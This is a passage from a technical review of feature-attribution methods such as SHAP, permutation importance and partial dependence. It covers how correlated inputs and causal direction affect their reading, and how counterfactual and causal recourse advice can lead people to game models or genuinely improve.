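Borgonovo and colleagues took conditional permutation importance as the true importance of the simulated inputs, which Hooker and Mentch had not done. By this measure, the importance of X₁ is 0.1667 with no correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 0.0332, because X₂ nearly determines X₁ and a realistic replacement for X₁ can't differ much from the original value. This puts X₁ below X₇, which has an importance of 0.0438 and a coefficient half as large. Ordinary shuffling of X₁ in the linear regression still gives it an importance of about 0.1667. That is correct if importance means the size of the coefficient, but five times too high if it means what X₁ adds to the other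 inputs.

Researchers have used both standards and disagree about which errors need correcting. *TRIP* (2025), which proposes a test for inflated permutation scores, includes a simulation with six correlated inputs and two independent ones. Ordinary shuffling ranked the two independent inputs below all the others except one with no effect, while conditional shuffling ranked them first. *TRIP* treats the conditional ranking as the real one. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), by contrast, calls a similar effect a distortion. In its simulation, the important input's score falls when a related input has a correlation of 0.8 with it, because a model retrained without the important input can use the related one instead and loses less accuracy.

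Hooker and Mentch show the same issue with real data on bicycle rentals. Shuffling temperature made a random forest's predictions of hourly rentals much worse, but a forest trained on shuffled temperatures predicted nearly as well as the original. Shuffling temperature after training therefore measured how much that forest relied on it, not whether a forest needs it to predict well.

Salih and colleagues developed a method that ranks inputs by repeatedly removing the top one and retraining the model. They compared its ranking with a benchmark that scores each heart measurement alone, by the average difference between men and women. The rank correlation with this benchmark was 0.61 for the new method and 0.38 for ordinary SHAP. But this difference does not show how much a measurement contributes to a model that also has the other eight, so a faithful explanation could disagree with the benchmark.

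Other studies judge explanations against a causal rule. In *Exploring the potential and limitations of deep learning and explainable AI*, Coupland, Scheidwasser and colleagues (2025) simulated 100,000 people from birth to their 16th birthday, using a causal graph with parameters from a Danish study. The inputs were three facts about the parents and yearly counts of three types of adverse experience, labelled Loss, SES and Dynamic. Twelve rules determined who became ill, and the researchers trained six types of model to predict the illness under each rule.

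SHAP did well on simple rules. When early losses counted for more than later ones, the scores showed both the type of event and the declining effect of age. Under a more complex rule, people became ill if a Dynamic event came before their first Loss, unless they also had SES events. One neural network predicted this with an average precision of 99.98%. Yet in a person who became ill, SHAP gave negative scores to all the Dynamic events, including the first, which had helped to cause the illness. SHAP did not show the role of these events correctly for any of the six models.

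Coupland and colleagues warn against treating predictive markers as causes, and their results support that warning. The results provide less evidence about correlated inputs, because the study varied the complexity of the rules and had no comparison with independent inputs. A rule about the order of two events is also hard to express with one number per event, even if the events are unrelated. The researchers judged the match by inspecting plots, some of them for individual people, so the study has no equivalent of the rank agreement in the Bank of England test.

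Explanations can also be judged by their stability, which doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose an index of 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after a small change such as retraining the model or adding a redundant input (for example, the same temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit). Many popular methods scored poorly. But a method that always gave every input the same score would reach the maximum of 1 on retraining, even though its explanations would be uninformative. Sengupta and colleagues therefore present the index as a supplement to tests of faithfulness and correctness.

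### Linear regression as a control

Linear regression is the most useful of the four models in the Bank of England test for finding the source of the error. If a linear regression recovers the true coefficients, its marginal Shapley values, permutation importance and partial dependence slopes must all follow those coefficients, however correlated the inputs are.

Cickovic and Serafino plot the results for each model separately, but their text describes a general decline and does not discuss linear regression. If linear regression's rankings stayed close to the truth, the decline in the other models would come from what those more flexible models learned and how they extrapolate. If linear regression's rankings also became less accurate, correlation could not have caused this through the formula for SHAP or permutation importance.

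With 50,000 rows, poorly estimated coefficients are an unlikely cause. Suppose each input has a standard deviation of 1, and the other 49 inputs account for 90% of the variance in one of them. The standard error of that input's coefficient would be only about 1.4% of the standard deviation of the noise. An error that small could reorder the top ten only if the noise were very large or the coefficients very close together.

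The mismatch between importance scores and coefficients more likely comes from using the coefficients as the benchmark. SHAP and permutation scores depend on an input's spread as well as its coefficient. An input with a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 moves the output more than one with a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so ranking them by coefficient would put them in the wrong order. If the process that created the correlations also made the spreads unequal, even a perfect explanation of a perfect model would disagree with the coefficients. A penalized regression, or software set to compute conditional scores, could also cause a mismatch.

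### Separating the sources of error

In a simulation, researchers can separate the sources by changing one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Fitted model:** Apply the explanation method to the equation that generated the data and then to the trained model. Any difference in the scores comes from the model.
- **Explanation method:** Keep the model and use more background rows or shuffles until the scores settle. Then compare several equally accurate models on the artificial rows. If they agree on real cases but not on artificial ones, the scores depend on extrapolation.
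- **Yardstick:** Keep the scores and compare them with several definitions of the truth, such as coefficients multiplied by spread, or the loss of accuracy after retraining without an input.

Applying the first check to the Bank of England test would mean adding the true equation as a fifth model. If SHAP ranked the equation's inputs correctly, that would rule out both the SHAP formula and the yardstick as causes of any ranking errors for the other four models.

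Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, make part of this separation exact for effect plots. At each point of a partial dependence or accumulated local effects plot,

mean squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many repetitions, while variance is the scatter between them. Model bias and variance come from training, and estimation bias and variance come from drawing the plot with a limited number of rows. For partial dependence, the estimation variance is inversely proportional to the number of rows. In simulations, it made little difference whether the rows had also been used for training. Averaging over models trained on different parts of the data reduced the model variance, especially for models that had fitted noise. *Imputation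 Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) applies similar distinctions to permutation importance and SHAP.

Heiß and colleagues measure a plot's error by comparing it with the same plot drawn for the true function, so the error can be zero even if the plot does not show the effect the reader wants to know. For example, a partial dependence plot of Loftus and colleagues' exact salary equation would have zero error, although it omits the effect that parental income has on salary through school funding.

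With real data, nobody knows the true equation. An analyst can still retrain a model to see how much its scores vary, and can group correlated inputs, as Cickovic and Serafino recommend. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, the two inputs together score 1 under both models. But retrained models can agree and still be wrong. When Hooker and Mentch averaged 100 random forests, the average still depended on X₂ in regions without data, although X₂ had no effect on the target.

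## When the inputs are effects of what is predicted

Even a correct explanation of an accurate model can mislead someone who reads the scores as a list of causes. The risk is greatest in anticausal prediction, such as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Let the target Y be the severity of an infection, on a scale where it follows a standard normal distribution. Two blood tests each measure it with independent noise that has a variance of 1:

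X₁ = Y + N₁

X₂ = Y + N₂

The best prediction of Y is f = (x₁ + x₂)/3. The weights sum to less than 1 because part of any unusual reading is probably noise. For a patient with readings of 1 and 1, the model returns 2/3, and marginal, conditional and causal Shapley values all give each test a score of 1/3. These scores are also consistent with the statistical association property, because both readings are related to Y. But if a drug lowered the first reading by 1 and did nothing else, the output would fall by 1/3 but the infection would be as severe as before.

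Now suppose that X₁ and X₂ are the levels of two pollutants in a person's home, and Y is the severity of their asthma. Both pollutants come partly from the same traffic, so they are correlated. Each has a variance of 2, their covariance is 1, and

Y = (X₁ + X₂)/3 + noise

where the noise has a variance of 1/3. If all these variables are normally distributed, the data look exactly like the infection data. Training therefore leads to the same model, and marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same as before. In this world, however, lowering one pollutant by 1 lowers the severity by 1/3.

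Janzing and colleagues can accept this, since an auditor who asks what the program does with an input gets the right answer whether the inputs cause Y or Y causes them. A doctor can also use the scores to see which tests are informative. But someone who wants to change Y needs to know the causal direction, and the scores don't show it. Even cc-Shapley, which requires a graph that includes the target, gives each blood test a score of 1/2, because it is meant to credit evidence as well as causes.

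### When an effect plot shows a causal effect

In the pollutant world, the partial dependence plot for X₁ has a slope of 1/3, which is the pollutant's true effect on Y. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, explain when this happens. Pearl's back-door adjustment formula, from 1993, does the same averaging as the plot, but with the expected value of the target instead of the model's output:

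E[Y | do(Xⱼ = x)] = Σ E[Y | Xⱼ = x, X_rest = r] · p(r)

The sum runs over all values r of the other inputs. If the model has learned the expected value of Y for every combination of inputs, the plot and the formula are identical. The formula gives the causal effect under two conditions:

- None of the other inputs is an effect of Xⱼ, whether direct or indirect.
- The other inputs block every back-door path, meaning every route through the graph between Xⱼ and Y that has an arrow into Xⱼ at its start.

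Holding the middle variable fixed blocks a chain or a fork but opens a route through a collider.

In the pollutant world, the only back-door path leads from X₁ back to the traffic and then through X₂ to Y, and X₂ blocks it. In the infection world, the back-door path is the single arrow from Y to X₁. No other variable lies on that path, so no other input can block it, however many tests the hospital adds. Zhao and Hastie make the same point with students' grades. If hours of study determine grades, a teacher can still regress hours on grades to estimate how long each student studied. Giving a student a few extra points would raise the estimate, but the student would not have studied any longer.

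The analyst must choose carefully which other inputs to hold fixed. In one of Zhao and Hastie's graphs, X₄ affects both X₁ and Y, so it has to be held fixed. But X₄ is also a collider on the path X₁ ← X₃ → X₄ ← X₅ → Y, and fixing it opens that path, so the analyst must also fix X₃ or X₅. The formula also requires data for the combinations of inputs it averages over, and there can be no earnings data for a 20-year-old with 30 years in work.

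Zhao and Hastie applied the idea to the Boston housing data to ask how air pollution affects home prices. The curves from three kinds of tree-based model suggested that prices hardly respond to nitric oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. To read this as causal, they had to assume that pollution affects none of the other predictors and that these predictors block every back-door path. They call the first assumption quite reasonable, but it is open to doubt because dirty air may drive richer residents away, which would change the proportion of lower-class residents, one of the predictors. They leave open whether the drop is causal.

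Interpreting marginal Shapley values causally requires stronger assumptions than interpreting a single partial dependence plot that way. Each value v(S) is a partial dependence calculation for the inputs in S, and the Shapley formula uses every possible set of inputs. The back-door result applies to every set only if no input affects another and no hidden cause of an input affects the target except through other inputs. The pollutant world meets these conditions, but few real datasets do.

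### Brain activity before and after an event

Neuroscientists face the question of direction in every experiment, because brain activity can be a reaction to one event and a cause of the next. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out what each kind of model can establish. An encoding model predicts brain activity from the experimental condition, such as which sound a person heard. A decoding model predicts the condition from brain activity. The two models test a feature of the activity in different ways:

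- **Encoding:** Is the feature related to the condition when taken alone?
- **Decoding:** Does the feature still help to predict the condition once all the other features are known?

The answers mean different things depending on whether the activity follows a stimulus the researchers chose at random or precedes the participant's response.

| Related alone? | Helps given the rest? | Activity follows a stimulus | Activity precedes a response |
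|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Unknown | Effect | Inconclusive |
| No | Unknown | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Unknown | Yes | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Unknown | No | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| No | No | Not an effect, gives no context | Not a cause, gives no context |

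A feature that "gives context" acts as a suppressor.

Small causal graphs show why the results for decoding are inconclusive. If a stimulus affects X₁ and X₁ affects X₂, then X₂ is an effect of the stimulus but adds no information about it once X₁ is known. If the stimulus and X₂ both affect X₁, then X₂ helps to decode the stimulus even though the stimulus does not affect it. When the features are measured before a response, a hidden process may affect both X₁ and the response, while X₂ affects X₁. Both features then help to predict the response, although neither causes it.

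These results matter for feature attribution because a model that predicts a target from many inputs is a decoding model. Even a perfect list of the inputs the model needs would give only the findings in the third and fourth rows of the table, which are inconclusive whichever way the arrows point. To learn more, an analyst also has to test each input's relationship to the target separately.

The clearest positive result, in the first row, depends on the random choice of stimulus, which rules out a hidden cause of both the stimulus and the brain activity. Diseases aren't assigned at random, so a symptom related to a disease may share a cause with it, such as old age, without being its effect. The rules also assume that no causal effects cancel exactly and that the tests detect every dependence. In practice, researchers treat a feature as irrelevant when they find too little evidence that it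 matters, so a small study could mistake a weak direct effect for an indirect one.

Weichwald and colleagues tried the rules on brain recordings from 18 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan an arm movement. With the encoding model alone, they could identify effects of the instruction but could not tell direct effects from indirect ones. Comparing it with a decoding model suggested that the instruction directly changed rhythms over the sensorimotor or visual areas. Regions such as the precuneus seemed to respond only because other parts of the brain had changed. An effect is direct only relative to the features in the study, since measuring another feature could reveal an intermediate step.

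They also examined a claim from a review of emotional memory, that the amygdala improves memory by modulating the hippocampus. The claim predicts that amygdala activity is related to memory but adds no information about memory once hippocampal activity is known. The same pattern would appear if the hippocampus affected both the amygdala and memory, so finding it would justify only the conclusion that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory.

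### Reading the scores backwards

Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, argue that an analyst who knows the causal direction can supply it, even if the scores don't reveal it. They write that models measure correlation and that users merely assume the inputs are causes. When the inputs are reactions to the target, they argue, an analyst can compute the scores as usual and then read them as describing how the inputs respond.

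Kaeberlein and Alikhani tested the idea on 23,801 comments that fans of American football teams posted on Reddit during games between 2023 and 2025. Existing software estimated each team's probability of winning at the time of the comment. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict that probability from the text, and scored the words with LIME, SHAP and a simpler method that deletes one word at a time. A comment on Reddit does not affect the game, so they read a high score as a sign that fans use the word when their team is winning.

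Many of the results are plausible. Words such as "terrible", "worst" and "garbage" pointed to losing, while "catch", "drive" and "kick" pointed to winning. Kaeberlein and Alikhani conclude that fans make subjective judgments when their team is behind and describe concrete actions when it is ahead. The study shows that a model trained to predict a cause from its effects can pick up informative associations and suggest hypotheses about behaviour.

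The predictions were rough, with a mean squared error of 0.074. If the probabilities of winning were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always guessing 50% would give an error of 0.083. Kaeberlein and Alikhani report no such baseline, so it is hard to tell how much the network learned.

A more basic problem is that a word's score also depends on the other words in the comment. LIME linked "announcers" with winning, which Kaeberlein and Alikhani explain by saying that fans of a team that is playing well become defensive about criticism. They quote a comment that fits this explanation. But the score could also arise if fans mentioned announcers equally often whether they were winning or losing. Suppose that:

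- 10% of comments mention announcers, whatever the score in the game.
- 60% of those comments also contain "terrible", again whatever the score.
- Of the other comments, 30% contain "terrible" when the team is losing and 10% when it is winning.

If the team is winning half the time, a comment with "terrible" but not "announcers" implies a 25% chance that it is winning. A comment with both words implies a 50% chance, because complaints about announcers don't depend on how the game is going. Deleting "announcers" from a comment with both words lowers the prediction by 0.25, so the word has a score of +0.25 in most comments that contain it. Someone who took this score as a measure of how winning affects word use would wrongly conclude that fans talk about announcers more when their team is winning.

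Comparing how often fans used each word when ahead and when behind would distinguish the two explanations, but the study does not include this test. Because the game comes before the comment, what Weichwald and colleagues call an encoding model would answer the question more directly. Even that comparison would not prove that winning makes fans use a word. For example, "DPOY" (Defensive Player of the Year) was also linked with winning, but a team with such a player probably leads more often, and its fans have more reason to mention him whatever the score.

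### How researchers read scores

Some published studies describe Shapley values as causal effects. Schwartz, Steele and colleagues (2022), in *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments*, call them a well-established method for "quantifying causal effects". But before they trained models on records of 9,504 patients, they drew a causal graph with ten groups of variables and used it to decide which variables to hold fixed for each question.

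One question was why some patients walk with their feet turned inwards or outwards. According to the Shapley values, each degree of twist in the shin bone turned the foot by about 0.6 degrees, and each degree of twist in the thigh bone by about 0.3. Schwartz and colleagues compared these estimates with results from patients who had surgery to correct one of the two bones. In those patients, the foot's angle changed by about 0.7 degrees per degree of correction to the shin bone and 0.3 per degree of correction to the thigh bone. Because surgery is an intervention, this supports the causal reading far better than a plausible ranking would, although the operations were not randomly assigned.

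The study's other scores depend on the graph and lack such a check. If spasticity contributes to muscle contractures, for instance, a model with both as inputs holds the contractures fixed and omits the part of spasticity's effect that passes through them. Schwartz and colleagues could test only a few of the graph's predictions, many of which were true by definition. They also left out a standard scale of severity because they could not tell which way its arrow should point. Clinicians treat the scale as a measure of the underlying condition, but they assign its levels by observing skills such as climbing stairs, which the impairments affect.

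Schwartz and colleagues warn that even a correct causal score may not predict the result of treatment. A patient might respond to surgery on the thigh bone by rotating the pelvis, which could cancel half the benefit.

Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*. They used data from 7,773 fertility treatment cycles to predict live births. The woman's age had the highest average SHAP score (0.494), followed by embryo quality (0.451). They warn that these scores describe associations within the model and do not show that changing an input would change the chance of a birth. But they also write that age "exerts greater influence" than embryo quality on differences between patients, which a reader could easily take as a causal claim.

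The inputs in this study justify the warning. The embryo-quality code also records whether doctors transferred one embryo or two, and the number of embryos is a separate input, so the model can get the same information from either. The cycle number, another input with a high score, is partly a record of past failures. A woman in her fourth treatment cycle has often had three failed cycles, and whatever caused those failures may also lower her chances now. Changing the recorded cycle number to one would raise the model's prediction without improving her chances.

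Sarpong and Commey list three misreadings that they say have appeared in published applied papers, though they neither cite the papers nor count them:

- An input caused the prediction.
- Raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its score.
- One input matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon.

The three are wrong to different degrees. The first is defensible if it refers only to the program. The second is false even for the simple infection model, where a first reading of 3 has a marginal score of 1, but raising that reading by one unit adds only 1/3 to the output. The third is about the world, and the direction of the causal arrows matters most for it.

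A score can even have the opposite sign to the one a decision-maker needs. Zhao and Hastie describe a case where researchers trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia, and one model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern in the data was real, because hospital policy sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital used the model to decide who could safely go home, asthma patients would lose the care that had kept their risk low.

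### How explanations change readers' beliefs

Readers without training in statistics may be more likely to make such mistakes. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this with counterfactual explanations in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors. Some plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree, and some seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant. Others are more likely to be effects of a high salary, such as renting a penthouse or wearing expensive clothes.

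One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict a salary below £30,000 for Tom. A third group also read an explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how well each factor predicts salary and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to earn more.

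The group given explanations made significantly stronger recommendations than either other group. It did not rate the factors as better predictors than the second group did, so the explanations seem to have changed beliefs about causes in particular. The difference appeared for most factors but was not significant for education and type of employer, which participants already rated highly.

A second experiment with 271 people repeated the result and tested a remedy. Some participants also read a short note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher salaries. Among people who saw both the explanation and the note, recommendations fell to about the same level as among people who saw only the prediction.

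The AI system was fictional, and its explanations were unusually strong because each implied that a single change, even buying an office plant, would reverse the prediction. The experiments did not test numerical scores, which may suggest causes less strongly than a sentence about what would have happened. The note made people more cautious in general, but anyone who wanted to help Tom still had to work out which factors were effects of salary.

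## When people act on an explanation

Researchers use the term recourse for advice on what a person should change to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. A lender might tell a rejected applicant to save more, and an employer might tell a candidate to get another degree. Following such advice can take years, so a mistaken assumption about the inputs harms these people more than it harms someone who only looks at a chart. Advice that leaves out links between inputs can recommend more change than necessary or fail to work. Advice based on mistaking an effect of the target for a cause can change the model's output but not the target, and it may stop working once the lender or employer retrains the model.

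### Three kinds of advice

Recourse comes in three main forms, each with its own optimisation problem. In the table, x is the person's current features, f = 1 is a favourable decision, Y = 1 is a favourable value of the target (such as a repaid loan), and t is a probability the adviser chooses (such as 0.95).

| Advice | Find the cheapest | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | case x′ | f(x′) = 1 |
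| Causal recourse | action a | P(f = 1 afterwards, given x and do(a)) ≥ t |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | action a | P(Y = 1 afterwards, given x and do(a)) ≥ t |

Wachter and colleagues proposed the nearest counterfactual, which is the closest case that the model would accept, but it doesn't specify how the person could reach that case. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, search for an action instead, and use a structural causal model of the features to work out what else the action would change. They still judge the action by the predictive model's output. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, require the action to lead to a favourable value of the target itself, so their causal model has to include the target too.

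### A raise that also increases savings

In the main example from Karimi and colleagues, a lender approves a loan if

salary + 5 · savings ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. Changing one input at a time gives two ways to close the gap: a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3 · salary + U

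Here U is everything else that affects savings, which is $2,500 for this applicant. An extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the lender's total directly and 5 · 0.3 = $1.50 through savings, so a raise of $25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000 is enough.

| Advice | Salary | Savings | Lender's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 |
| Counterfactual, salary only | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 |
| Counterfactual, savings only | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 |
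| Causal recourse | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 |

Following the $100,000 advice would work, but the raise would be two and a half times as large as necessary. At that salary, savings would rise to $32,500 and the lender's total to $262,500. The applicant would have to spend the extra $7,500 to match the second row exactly.

In other cases the advice may not work at all. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who want a better rice harvest and learn from a counterfactual that a higher field would help. If every 100 metres of height also lowers the temperature by 1 °C, the cold could cancel the gain. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing the features named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the case it describes only if those features affect no other features.

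The result also depends on the form of the action. The do-operator cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but many real actions add to what those causes produce. Suppose the applicant gets a $6,000 raise, borrows $2,000 from family and keeps saving at the same rate. Savings rise by $2,000 from the loan and $1,800 from the raise, which brings the lender's total to exactly $225,000. If the analyst instead models the family loan as do(savings = 27,000), the raise no longer affects savings and the total comes to only $216,000. Karimi and colleagues allow for both kinds of action, so the analyst has to choose between them.

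The counterfactual search returned the savings option for this example because it measured the difficulty of each change by dividing it by the feature's range in the data. By this measure, saving another $5,000 is about twice as hard as getting a $10,000 raise. Many applicants would disagree, so the advantage of causal recourse depends on how well the measure of difficulty reflects a person's situation.

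In a test on German credit data, a model classed a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 as a risky customer. The counterfactual advice was to wait six years, whereas causal recourse recommended applying a year later for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. For 50 rejected applicants, following the counterfactual advice took on average 39% more effort than causal recourse when the lender used a logistic regression, and 65% more when it used a decision tree. Causal recourse could not have required more effort, since its search can also choose the actions that a counterfactual implies. The test therefore shows only how large the reduction in effort can be, given the researchers' measure of effort and the causal equations they fitted.

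### Gaming and improvement

Causal recourse accounts for links between inputs, but it can still recommend changing an effect of the target. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to decide whom to interview for a software job. Past candidates who got interviews often had a master's degree or were active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A degree teaches people to program, so it causes skill, but GitHub activity is an effect of skill, because skilled people tend to publish more. A rejected candidate could raise their activity with a tool that posts changes automatically every day, without getting better at programming.

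Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, call a response gaming if it changes the output but not the target, and improvement if it changes both. For a whole population, they define the improvement that a model f encourages as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

They also use a hiring example, and point out that causation could run the other way, since contributing to public software projects may make people better programmers. A candidate could then change the same column of data either by writing real code, which might teach them something, or by making automatic posts, which would not.

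A model that uses only effects of the target does not always encourage gaming. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the model uses one effect of the target, but people find it easier to change that effect together with a cause of the target than to change it alone. For instance, a candidate might find it easier to build a portfolio while taking a course, and would then learn something from the course. To predict whether people will game a model, an analyst needs to know both the causal graph and how difficult people find each action.

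König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup compared the three kinds of advice in simulations with known causal equations. In one setting, all the inputs were causes of the target. In another, a model predicted programming skill from education, experience and GitHub activity. In a third, a hospital used causes such as vaccination and symptoms such as fever to admit only visitors who were unlikely to have Covid. The table shows the results for a required probability of 0.95, using the versions of causal recourse that rely on the full causal equations.

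| Setting | Advice | Favourable target afterwards | Accepted by original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only causes | Counterfactual | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 3.08 |
| | Causal | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| | Improvement-focused | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 4.08 |
| Skill | Counterfactual | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.34 |
| | Causal | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
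| | Improvement-focused | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| | Causal | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| | Improvement-focused | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.97 |

In the skill setting, counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only that candidates work on their GitHub profiles. The original model accepted everyone who did, but practically none of them became qualified. Improvement-focused methods recommended getting a degree or more experience, at about a hundred times the cost of causal recourse. The researchers set these costs themselves, so the ratio only illustrates the trade-off.

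Gaming is impossible in the setting with only causes, but people who followed the first two kinds of advice still had a favourable target less than half the time. Those methods look for the smallest change that gets a person accepted, and the model accepts anyone whose estimated probability of a favourable target is at least 0.5.

The refitted models were trained on the same data as the original, which included no one who had followed the advice. König and colleagues conclude that advice aimed only at acceptance is unlikely to work on such models. Their figures are more mixed, with 60% to 76% of people still accepted in the first two settings and nearly everyone in the Covid setting. Gaming can therefore still work after a refit if the data stay the same.

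Advice that improves the target also tends to satisfy the model, and the size of this benefit has a simple bound. Suppose an action gives people a probability γ of a favourable target, and the model's average score for them afterwards is also γ. Let c be the score needed for acceptance and η the share of people who exceed it. Their scores are at most 1 and everyone else's are at most c, so

γ ≤ η · 1 + (1 − η) · c, which gives η ≥ (γ − c) / (1 − c)

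With γ = 0.95 and c = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90% of them. A well-fitted model meets the condition on the average score, at least across groups of similar people, if the advice changes only causes of the target, no hidden variable confounds the relationships, and the new feature values occur in the training data.

### When the model learns from people who followed the advice

Gaming fares even worse when the new training data include people who acted on the advice. In a smaller version of the hospital example, half the visitors are vaccinated. Infection rates are 9% among the vaccinated and 91% among the rest, and symptoms match infection 95% of the time. The trained model admits everyone without symptoms. Causal recourse therefore recommends that people with symptoms suppress them, for instance with cough drops, because this takes less effort than getting vaccinated.

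The model classifies 95% of these people correctly before they take the cough drops, but only 5% afterwards. When König and colleagues retrained it on 2,000 visitors from before the advice and 2,000 from after, the new model rejected every unvaccinated visitor, whatever their symptoms. The cough drops then worked only for visitors who were already vaccinated, about 13% of those the hospital first turned away.

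The 2025 paper by König and colleagues works out when this can happen. It calls advice performatively valid if everyone who follows it and satisfies the original model also satisfies the best possible model trained on any mixture of old data and data from people who followed the advice. The retrained model sees people's features but not whether they acted on advice. Suppose that, among people with the same features, those who followed advice are just as likely to be qualified as those who did not. Adding them to the data then leaves the probability for those features unchanged, and the model continues to accept them. In symbols, advice is performatively valid if

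A ⊥ Y_after | X_after

This means that once the new features are known, the action A carries no further information about the new value of the target.

König and colleagues then prove that, if there are no hidden confounders, advice can become invalid in only two ways:

- The action depends on effects of the target, because either the model or the method that generates the advice uses them.
- The action changes a direct effect of the target.

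The proof uses a graph that contains every variable twice, before and after the action, and depends on whether any path between the action and the new target is open. The model's inputs include all the new features, among them the causes of the target, and conditioning on these causes blocks every path through them. If the action changes an effect of the target, that effect becomes a collider between the action and the target, and conditioning on it opens a path. If the action depends on an old effect, it carries information about hidden influences on the target, such as a candidate's talent, which may persist after the action. If the graph has no arrow from the action to an effect or from an old effect to the action, no open path remains.

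The danger of changing an effect is easy to see in another of their examples. Patients in a closed psychiatric ward ask to spend a day outside. The staff's model uses a long-term score C and a short interview about the patient's mood that day, E. Let higher values mean that a day out is safer, and let

Y = C + noise

E = Y + noise

where C and both noises are independent standard normal variables and the day out is safe if Y is at least 0. The model approves patients for whom C + E is at least 0. A patient with C = −1 can pass by giving answers that raise E to 1. But these answers are no longer evidence of mood, so the probability that the day out is safe is only 16%, not the 50% that the model assumes. A model retrained on such cases will reject patients with these scores, including those who answered honestly.

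Advice can also fail when it changes only a cause. Suppose half of all candidates have a degree, and each candidate has a hidden level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Candidates are qualified if their autonomy exceeds 0.55 without a degree, or 0.45 with one. Among candidates without a degree, only qualified people are active on GitHub, while everyone with a degree is active. The model accepts all candidates with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified, and rejects only those with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

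The rejected candidates all have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they get a degree, only those above 0.45 become qualified, which is 0.10 / 0.55, or 18%. Once they make up a fifth of the people with degrees in the training data, the share qualified in that group is

0.8 · 0.55 + 0.2 · 0.18 ≈ 0.476

This is below 0.5, so the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree. With a required probability of 0.5, an improvement-focused method that uses the full causal equations would not have recommended the degree, because it would have calculated the 18%. A version that uses only the causal graph would have estimated 55%.

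Neither of the possible sources of failure in the theorem always causes failure. König and colleagues give two conditions under which advice to change only causes stays valid even if the model uses effects. The first is that chance influences are drawn afresh each time, as the patient's mood might be. The second is that the new features provide as much information about the hidden influences as the old ones did. This holds, for example, when each equation is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, or a product of the causes and noise.

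The experiments compared counterfactuals, causal recourse and improvement-focused advice in five simulated settings and in a model of college admissions fitted to real data on first-year grades. Each setting included one cause and one effect of the target. A third of the data for retraining came from people who had followed the advice. In the admissions setting, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for counterfactuals and causal recourse. For improvement-focused advice, acceptance stayed the same in all six settings.

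These results agree with the theory, but the researchers had made effects easier to change than causes so that counterfactuals and causal recourse would always recommend changing effects. The experiments show how much harm such advice does, but not how often real systems give it. In three of the settings, including college admissions, the equations are weighted sums or products, so the theory already guaranteed the good result for improvement-focused advice. The other three settings are weak evidence that this result holds more widely.

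The theorem does not cover hidden confounders. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) gives the example of a car insurer whose model sets lower premiums for minivans because defensive drivers tend to buy them. Owning a minivan is neither a cause nor an effect of accident risk. But if reckless drivers buy minivans to get the discount, the association weakens, and the discount may disappear when the model is retrained.

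The 2021 paper also mentions a case in which people really do become more qualified but are still rejected. If a company has ten vacancies and a hundred candidates get a degree on its advice, it may raise the threshold because it can't hire them all.

### Training the model with the response in mind

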